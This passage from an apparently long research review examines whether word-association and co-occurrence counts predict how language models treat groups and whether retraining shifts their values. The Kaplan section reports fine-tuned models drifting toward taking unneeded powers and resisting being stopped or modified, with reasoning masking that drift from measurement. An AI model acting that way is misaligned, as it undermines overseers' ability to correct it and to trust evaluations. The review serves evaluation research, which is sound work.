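2. Put the target word into a fixed opening: "These words are associated: immigrant and".
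3. Record how strongly the model favours each attribute word as the next word.
4. Convert these scores into shares that add up to 1.

The last step uses the softmax function. If z(v, t) is the model's raw score for attribute word v after target word t, the share of v is

p(v, t) = e^z(v, t) ÷ Σ e^z(u, t)

where the sum runs over every attribute word u on the list. For words that consist of a single token, this is the same as dividing each word's probability by the total for the list. If the four words above have probabilities of 0.0004, 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.0002, their shares are 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2.

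Using shares makes a large difference. To score how pleasant a word is, Hodel and colleagues subtract the average share of 25 unpleasant words, such as "murder" and "vomit", from the average share of 25 pleasant ones, such as "love" and "sunrise". With one of their two openings, GPT-2's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with people's ratings of the same words, compared with 0.02 without the conversion to shares.

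Shares and PMI correct for different things. If retraining doubled the probability of all four words in the example, the shares would not change. But if it doubled the probability of "burden" alone, after every target word, the share of "burden" after "immigrant" would rise from 0.40 to 0.57, though the change was not specific to immigrants. A developer would still need to compare "immigrant" with "citizen" to see this.

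To test whether the metric predicts what a model writes, Hodel and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to rate the pleasantness of 399 words from 1 to 5, and got usable answers for all but one. The correlation between the metric and the model's ratings was 0.73, which is high for this kind of research. In another test, the metric was fairly good at predicting whether the related model Mistral-7B would classify a phrase from a film review as positive or negative.

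In the same experiment, Mistral's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with ratings that American students gave the words in the 1980s. The students' ratings therefore predicted the model's answers better than its own probabilities did, at 0.73. Nearly everyone agrees that "vomit" is less pleasant than "sunrise", and any reasonable measure will reflect that agreement. To detect a value shift, a measure has to pick up differences between two versions of a model, but a high score on this test mostly reflects what the two versions would have in common.

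The outcome is also very similar to the association used to predict it. A model that tends to follow "sunrise" with pleasant words will naturally rate it as pleasant. Most of the 399 words do not refer to social groups, and the experiment involved no decisions about people. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the Mistral models from 2023, so the results may not hold for current chatbots, which have had far more extensive post-training.

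Another weakness is that the results depend on the wording of the opening. Hodel and colleagues chose their two openings by testing different wordings on GPT-2 and comparing the results with human data, including some of the data they later used to evaluate the metric. On a task about how closely two words are related, GPT-2's correlation with human judgements was 0.57 with the opening meant for single words and 0.74 with the one meant for longer phrases. The best earlier result was 0.66, so the new metric beat it only with the second opening.

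### Chilean surnames

Abdullah X (2026) compared associations with decisions in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*. Research on more than four million residents of Santiago had shown that certain surnames are concentrated in the city's wealthy neighbourhoods. Abdullah X used ten surnames with elite connotations and ten common ones, and included ten rare ones to check that models were reacting to status and not just to an unusual name.

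The study measured associations by asking each of eight recent models to divide 100 points among possible answers to questions about a surname, such as how prestigious a university someone with that name had attended. It measured decisions by having the models score invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared several times, with the same qualifications but a different name each time.

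Seven of the eight models gave the elite surnames significantly more points for high status than the common ones. Differences in the decisions were tiny:

| Model | Association gap (points out of 100) | Decision gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −0.049 |
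| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −0.034 |

Both gaps are the result for elite surnames minus the result for common ones. Five models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small effect for them. The two GPT models' results were too noisy to pass. Llama's gap was only just significant and close to the margin.

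Across the eight models, the correlation between the association gap and the decision gap in score points was 0.201 (p = 0.633). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the true correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative. The standardised gaps in the table, which adjust for differences in how the models score, give a correlation of about −0.19. Abdullah X calls the estimate imprecise. A finer analysis of 80 combinations of model and surname pair found a correlation of 0.065, which makes a strong link less likely.

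The results for individual models are better evidence than the correlation. Gemini gave elite surnames 62 more points for high status, then scored the candidates almost identically. This case shows that a model can have a strong association that barely affects its decisions, at least in this kind of task. A developer who inferred from Gemini's answers about surnames that it would discriminate in these decisions would have been wrong.

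However, the direct questions may have exaggerated the associations because they required the models to guess. When the models could instead answer that a surname was not enough information, four of the eight did so every time. Qwen's gap, for example, fell from 36.85 points to zero. These surnames are also associated with wealth in Santiago, so a model that makes the connection may simply be well informed. Neither version of the questions shows how often the models would mention status unprompted, which is closer to what a co-occurrence count measures.

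The decisions were also artificial. Every candidate came with four kinds of relevant evidence, and most prompts specified how much weight to give each kind. Removing the weights did not produce a significant preference for elite names after correction for multiple tests, but those prompts still included the evidence. Other research cited in the study did find that names affected language models' hiring and salary recommendations. Repeating the tests and trying them in English were planned only if spending stayed below $6.75. Spending had reached $7.10, so neither was done.

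### Changing the associations in word embeddings

The only experiments here that deliberately changed associations used word embeddings. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) examined the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which scores how similar groups of words are to one another. They write that researchers designed WEAT to show that embeddings contain human-like biases, and that others later used it to predict bias in applications, by a "somewhat muddy logical journey". They knew of no research that had tested whether WEAT could be used this way.

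The researchers varied the bias in embeddings by removing sentences before training or by adjusting the finished embeddings. Removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens a stereotype, while removing sentences like "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. Adjusting the embeddings meant moving words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart. After each change, they recalculated the WEAT score and used the embeddings to train a system that either identified whom a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech. They then measured the difference in the system's accuracy between groups. For example, a biased pronoun system might correctly link "he" to the farmer in "The nurse treated the farmer because he was screaming" but fail when the pronoun is "she".

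Across hundreds of trained systems in English and Spanish, the correlation was moderately high in a handful of conditions and absent or negative in most. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should test applications directly. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) gave similar advice about BERT and related models in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, after finding that many bias metrics disagreed with one another and depended heavily on the choice of words and sentence templates. Two metrics that rank the same models differently cannot both predict the same outcome well.

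Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the 2020 experiment had mostly compared two different biases. Its WEAT scores measured whether embeddings linked men with careers, mathematics and science, and women with family and the arts, while its pronoun test concerned occupations such as physician and secretary. An embedding could easily have one bias without the other, so a low correlation would be weak evidence about whether associations predict what a model does.

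Katô and Miyao took the words for WEAT from the data used to test each application. For pronouns, they used the occupations in the test sentences together with "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they used PMI to find the words most typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about each group, excluded words that appeared in fewer than ten tweets, and made the final choice by hand. With matching words, WEAT had moderate to high correlations with some measures of application bias and little or no correlation with others. Mismatched words therefore explain part of the earlier result, but even associations measured with well-matched words don't reliably predict application bias.

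It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue that if the link is missing for simple embeddings, it is unlikely to appear in more complicated models. But an embedding is only the input to a separate system, which can learn to ignore the embedding's associations. In a chatbot, one network produces both the associations and the decisions, which could make the link stronger. However, post-training could weaken the link by teaching the chatbot to treat people alike regardless of what it associates with them.

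### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things:

| Study | Where the association was | Outcome | Compared across | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahia and colleagues | training text | sentence probabilities | sentence pairs | positive |
| Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld | training text | sentence probabilities | phrases | close to none |
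| Hodel and colleagues | next-word probabilities | ratings of words | words | strong |
| Abdullah X | answers to direct questions | scores for candidates | models | none detected |
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | word embeddings | errors of a separate system | altered embeddings | inconsistent |
| Katô and Miyao | word embeddings, matched words | errors of a separate system | altered embeddings | strong for some outcomes |

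None of these studies compared word counts from freely generated text with a model's decisions, though that comparison is the evidence the developer would most want.

Associations predict a model's behavior best when the outcome closely resembles the association, as when a model rates the pleasantness of words. They predict it less well when other information can influence the outcome. A candidate's score depends on grades and experience as well as a name, and if grades and experience are decisive, the name has little effect. Associations might predict decisions much better when there is little other evidence, as when a landlord asks a chatbot to choose between two nearly identical applications. An experiment that varied the amount of evidence could test this. Models that write out their reasoning before deciding might also identify an association and disregard it.

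Most of the models in the surname study treated elite and common names almost equally, so the differences between their decision gaps were largely noise, which no association measure could predict well. A study that included some models known to discriminate would be a fairer test.

A measure can have a correlation such as 0.73 across words and still be unable to detect value shifts between versions of a model, which is the comparison that matters most to the developer. Suppose the old chatbot uses hostile words near 1% of its mentions of doctors, 2% for students, 5% for immigrants and 20% for former prisoners, and rates these groups as tenants at 9, 7, 6 and 3 out of 10. The more often hostile words appear near a group, the lower its rating, so the rank correlation is a perfect −1. Suppose retraining then raises the figure for immigrants from 5% to 8% and leaves every rating unchanged. The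 rank correlation is still −1, although the changed association had no effect on treatment.

Comparing altered versions, as the embedding experiments did, avoids this problem. The mixed results of those experiments suggest that the developer should not expect a change in association to predict a change in treatment unless the two concern the same bias, and perhaps not even then. A count of "burden" near "immigrant" is more likely to predict how the chatbot describes immigrants in a summary than how it scores their job applications. A developer concerned about job applications would learn more by giving both versions the same applications, with and without a mention of immigration, and comparing the scores.

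A weak association also does not rule out biased decisions. In the surname study, Llama had one of the smallest association gaps but the largest decision gap in favour of elite names, though even that gap was small. Qwen scored candidates with elite or common surnames about 3 points lower when the surname was shown than when no surname was shown, and candidates with rare surnames about 6 points lower. Measuring the difference in status between elite and common surnames would not have revealed these lower scores.

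## How a co-occurrence measure could be validated

A developer can check a co-occurrence measure by changing a model by a known amount and seeing whether the count changes to match, much as a laboratory checks a scale with known weights. The developer can also retrain the model to change only its style, in which case a count that is supposed to measure attitude should stay the same.

### Texts mixed in known proportions

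Linguists used this approach well before today's chatbots existed. In *Measures for corpus similarity and homogeneity*, Kilgarriff and Rose looked for the best way to measure how similar two collections of text are. Few people have clear intuitions about millions of words, so they built collections whose similarity they already knew. The first contained text from a single periodical, the second had 90% from that periodical and 10% from another, the third had 80% and 20%, and so on. The first collection should be more like the second than the third, and many comparisons of this kind gave them known answers to test each measure against. With mixtures of the *British Medical Journal* and the *Guardian*, a chi-squared score for the 500 most frequent words got 97% of the answers right. Scores based on how well a simple language model of one collection predicted the other got about 89%.

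Some of the periodicals differed mainly in subject and others mainly in style. A formula that does well on this test detects differences between texts, but the test can't show whether it detects differences in subject or in style.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on a language model. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers to questions about politically sensitive topics in China. The answers came from DeepSeek-R1, which is evasive on these topics, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with DeepSeek's share ranging from 25% to 100%. As that share rose, the fine-tuned model's answers differed more from those of other chatbots, both by embedding distance and in an AI judge's ratings. But DeepSeek and Claude also write differently, so the embedding distance may partly reflect style.

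### Politically loaded words

An older study tested measures much closer to the developer's. *Methodological Insights in Detecting Subtle Semantic Shifts* (Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues, 2023) compared how political opponents use the same words on Reddit. The study used 12 English words, including "immigrants", "taxes" and "guns", from forums for supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and 12 Dutch words from a right-wing and a left-wing forum. A measure passed on a word if it found a larger difference between the opposing forums than between two random halves of one forum.

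Positive PMI passed on all 24 words. The researchers built a profile of each word from its PMI scores with the rest of the vocabulary, then compared the profiles from the two forums. Static embeddings, which give each word one list of numbers per forum, also passed on every word. Another method that passed on every word hid the word in each comment and had BERT, an early language model, predict the ten most likely substitutes. Among the predicted substitutes for "citizenship", "equality" was more typical of the Clinton forum and "nationality" of the Trump forum.

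Contextual embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model such as BERT computes separately for each occurrence of a word, did much worse. Depending on the model, distances between them passed the test for 6 to 8 of the Dutch words and 8 to 11 of the English ones.

Hoeken and colleagues then tested an extreme artificial change. In a copy of the Trump forum's comments, they replaced every "guns" with "taxes" and blanked out the original uses of "taxes", so that the word appeared only in sentences about firearms. The distance between the old and new uses of "taxes" should have been close to 0.715, the distance between "taxes" and "guns". It was 0.251, hardly more than the 0.242 among ordinary uses of "taxes". What BERT had learned about the word in pre-training apparently outweighed the new context. This version of BERT had passed on 11 of the 12 English words, so without the artificial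 change it might have looked fairly good.

The perfect result for PMI is less conclusive because all 12 English words were rarer in the Clinton forum. "Immigrants" occurred 2,230 times there and about 18,500 times in each half of the Trump forum. Rare words have noisier profiles, as Dubossarsky and colleagues found with historical texts, and noise alone could make the two forums look further apart than the two halves of the Trump forum. The Dutch results are harder to explain this way, because "socialist" and "capitalism" were several times as frequent in the left-wing forum as in either half of the right-wing one.

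The same PMI method correctly classified only 57% of 37 English words in a test of whether their meanings had changed since the nineteenth century, so success with one kind of change seems to be a poor guide to success with another. Comparing the forums also differs greatly from comparing two versions of one chatbot, because the forums contained text by different people about different events.

### Kaplan's instrument

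Kaplan's October 2026 study comes closer to the developer's problem, although it scored the answers with AI classifiers rather than word counts. It tested two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase.

Kaplan fine-tuned copies of both models on 6,000 medical questions with answers, keeping the questions and the amount of training the same but varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. The main comparisons were with the copy trained only on correct answers, not with the original model. This separates the effect of the harmful advice from the effects of fine-tuning itself.

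Thirty test questions checked whether the model would take resources or powers that its task did not require, and another thirty checked whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these questions came in six paraphrases. A further 35 prompts were harmful requests that the model should refuse. None of the prompts were about medicine. Every copy answered every prompt twice, and another Llama model classified each answer as aligned or not.

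The two sets of answers from the same copy differed about as much as chance would predict, so the instrument passed its null test. It could reliably detect shifts in self-interest as small as about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, and roughly 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. The classifier caused 2 to 16% of the variability in these comparisons, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier.

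A null test alone can't show that an instrument works, since a broken scale that always reads zero would pass it. Kaplan's earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), argues that an instrument should also detect a known loss, with the right sign and a plausible size. In that paper's check, the instrument got the direction and order of two known losses right, but the measured sizes differed from the predictions by a factor of about two.

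The study of harmful advice used training on a fully harmful dataset as its known change. With reasoning on, this training lowered Qwen's share of aligned answers on self-interest by 12 points. In a preliminary run, an average over seven areas of behaviour had shown no detectable change because the drift was concentrated in a few of them. A count pooled over a long list of moral words could hide a change in the same way.

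### Answers with and without reasoning

The main surprise came from the copies of Qwen with intermediate shares of harmful advice. Kaplan tested them with reasoning on and off, and used a published method to measure how far their internal states had moved in a direction associated with power-seeking.

| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) | Internal reading (% of full shift) |
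|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100 |

Drift here means a change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest. With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable drift until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same copies drifted steadily, although the drop at 25% could be chance. Llama behaved like Qwen with reasoning off, dropping 19 points when 75% of the training answers were harmful and 31 points when all of them were.

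A small amount of reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate experiment at 75% harmful, the drop was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning. Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to hide some of the drift, though this result is less certain. The reasoning did not seem to conceal bad intentions, since it was aligned about as often as the answers were.

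Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly right. The training answers contained no reasoning, so the training may mostly have changed how Qwen answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the model's original safety training. And reasoning pushed every copy towards the top of the scale, where scores have little room to differ. The last explanation can't account for much of a 30-point gap.

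The internal readings had a different weakness in that they detected changes in the model whether or not those changes were harmful. Training on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading by about twice the additional shift from harmful advice, yet it did not make Qwen's answers on self-interest less aligned. A word count that rises whenever a chatbot's style changes has the same weakness.

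### What this means for word counts

A measure taken from output text describes the model only under the settings that produced the text. If the developer counts "burden" in answers that follow reasoning and finds no change, retraining may still have changed how the chatbot answers without reasoning. Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money, so the developer should collect answers with and without reasoning and report the two counts separately. The developer should also count the word separately in the reasoning text, because a chatbot may list objections there and leave them out of its answer.

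It is unknown whether word counts would have tracked the drift in Kaplan's models. At 75% harmful with reasoning on, a classifier and a judge using a seven-point scale both missed the drift, even though they assessed whole answers. Word counts might have missed it too, or they might have picked up small differences in wording that both scorers did not register. Researchers can request most of the models' answers from Kaplan, so they could test this without training new models.

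Kaplan's advice to avoid questions on which a model starts at the top or bottom of the scale also applies to counts. If the old chatbot never writes "parasite" near "immigrant", the count is already zero and can't show an improvement.

### A test with four retrained models

In most of these tests, content and style could change together. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) shows this problem. It counted two-word terms typical of Democrats or Republicans in the US Congress, such as "gun violence" and "balanced budget". Across 48 news outlets, use of these terms correlated at 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' political bias. Rozado also applied the measure to two models with deliberately slanted training. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic terms, but RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones. Rozado could not tell whether LeftwingGPT had the stronger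 slant or Republican terms are just rarer in everyday English.

To separate the two, the developer would have to vary stance and vocabulary independently. The following design is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The developer retrains four copies of the old chatbot on answers to the same questions about immigration:

- **Neither changed.** The answers have the old chatbot's usual mix of stances and words.
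- **Stance changed.** More of the answers side against immigrants, but the vocabulary stays the same. "Immigrants pay in more than they take out" becomes "Immigrants take out more than they pay in", and "burden" appears near "immigrant" as often as before.
- **Vocabulary changed.** The stances stay the same, but "burden" replaces "strain" and "pressure" near "immigrant", in accusations and rebuttals alike.
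- **Both changed.** The answers combine the two alterations.

The developer fixes the vocabulary only in the training text. If it were also fixed in the chatbots' answers, the count could not change with stance. The developer asks all four chatbots new questions, none of which contains "burden", and lets them answer freely. If hostility to immigrants makes a chatbot write "burden" more often, the count should rise in the second copy even though its training never encouraged the word.

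Here are some possible results for the share of mentions of "immigrant" with "burden" nearby:

| Training | Count follows stance | Count follows vocabulary | Count follows both | Count needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither changed | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Stance changed | 8% | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| Vocabulary changed | 5% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| Both changed | 8% | 8% | 11% | 8% |

Only the first pattern supports reading a rise in the count as a change in stance. Under the second, the count measures word choice. Under the third, a rise could come from a change in stance or in word choice, so the developer would need other evidence to tell which. Under the last, a hostile stance raises the count only if the chatbot also favours the word "burden", so a low count would be weak evidence about stance. If all four copies stay at 5%, either the measure detects neither change or the training did not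 work. A rise in all four compared with the old chatbot would mean that retraining itself affects the count, perhaps by making answers longer.

The first pattern is unlikely for a raw count, because the third training set teaches the chatbot to write "burden" near "immigrant". PMI would not help much, since the word becomes more common mainly in that context. The sizes of the effects would still be useful. Suppose the four copies scored 5.0%, 5.6%, 8.0% and 8.7%, in the order of the table. Changing the stance adds 0.6 points with the old vocabulary and 0.7 with the new one, while changing the vocabulary adds about 3 points either way. If a real update raised the count by 3 points, a change in wording as large as the one tested could explain it, but the tested change in stance would be too small to do so. Training more copies with smaller amounts of each change would show whether the count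 rises in proportion.

The developer must also check that the training worked as intended. People who don't know which copy wrote each answer can label its stance. An AI judge would be cheaper, but *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reports that even rewrites that preserve meaning changed models' political judgements. A judge might therefore see a change of stance in the copy in which only the vocabulary changed. The labels should also cover a few unrelated topics, because *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model's stance on one political topic can shift its stance on others.

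Each copy needs several training runs with different random seeds, and enough text for an equivalence test to show that a count did not meaningfully change. But once the developer has the answers, they can try PMI, embeddings or a different word list on them with almost no extra work.

### Planted and natural changes

A measure might pass this test and still fail on an ordinary update, because planted changes can be unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice of the kind that Kaplan used. The training left traces in the models' internal activity even when they processed unrelated web text. Amplifying these traces made the models write about the training material in response to unrelated requests. For example, a model trained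 on risky financial advice brought up high-growth stocks when asked for a joke.

These traces are internal and may not appear in ordinary answers. But if a chatbot trained only on answers about immigration started to mention immigrants everywhere, a count would detect that change far more easily than a subtle shift after a routine update, so the test would exaggerate the measure's sensitivity.

Researchers can make planted changes more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes checking whether a deliberately altered model has the intended behaviour, whether it has kept its general abilities, and whether its output and internal activity still look natural. The paper checks general abilities with standard tests of knowledge and conversation. In one check of naturalness, an AI judge tries to tell the altered model's written reasoning from the original's,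 and accuracy near 50% means that it can't.

They applied these checks to 80 released models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. On average, the models kept 86% of the original's score for conversation but only 47% of its score for natural reasoning. Copies retrained with direct preference optimisation did significantly better on both. Wang and colleagues also recommend blending the altered model with the original:

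blended weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × altered weights

The weights are the model's internal settings, and *q* runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the fully altered one). The developer could also use intermediate values to alter the model by different amounts, although its behaviour might not change in proportion to *q*.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the remedy. In the study of narrow fine-tuning, mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, though it sometimes weakened the intended change. Wang and colleagues advise against adding ordinary chat data by default, because models trained that way lost conversational quality and natural reasoning in one of the collections they examined. The developer would therefore have to check each copy rather than rely on a standard training mix.

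Realistic training only partly addresses the objection. An ordinary update changes stance, vocabulary, length and format at once, in proportions nobody chose, so the measure should also be tested on ordinary updates. Bhatia and colleagues have published their code and data for tracing stances on immigration through training on widely used datasets. A researcher could count words in answers from the study's checkpoints and test whether the counts change with the stance labels. Planted changes are still a good first test, since a measure that misses a large, deliberate change is unlikely to detect a small, accidental one.

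### Using counts without full validation

A developer who has no time to validate a co-occurrence measure can still use counts to decide which answers people should read. Arbabi and Kerschbaum recommend a similar approach for their own measures, using embedding distance as a first screen, since it takes little compute, and then a judge with written criteria to confirm what it finds. They found this way that DeepSeek's own chatbot service differed from other models on sensitive Chinese topics, while the same model hosted by Amazon did not.

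When the measure is used for screening, the threshold can be lenient because false alarms only add to the reading. Testing 200 words at the 5% level would flag about 10 by chance. Each might have 40 short passages, which makes 400 in total, or perhaps a day's reading. The readers may find, for example, that the count for "grateful" rose because the chatbot has started to describe immigrants as people who owe their hosts thanks. They can report this from the passages, without treating the count as a measure of values.

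The developer can also record how many flagged words reflect a real difference in how the chatbot treats immigrants. If only one in twenty does, the word list needs revision. The record won't include differences the counts miss, so the readers still need a random sample of the other answers.
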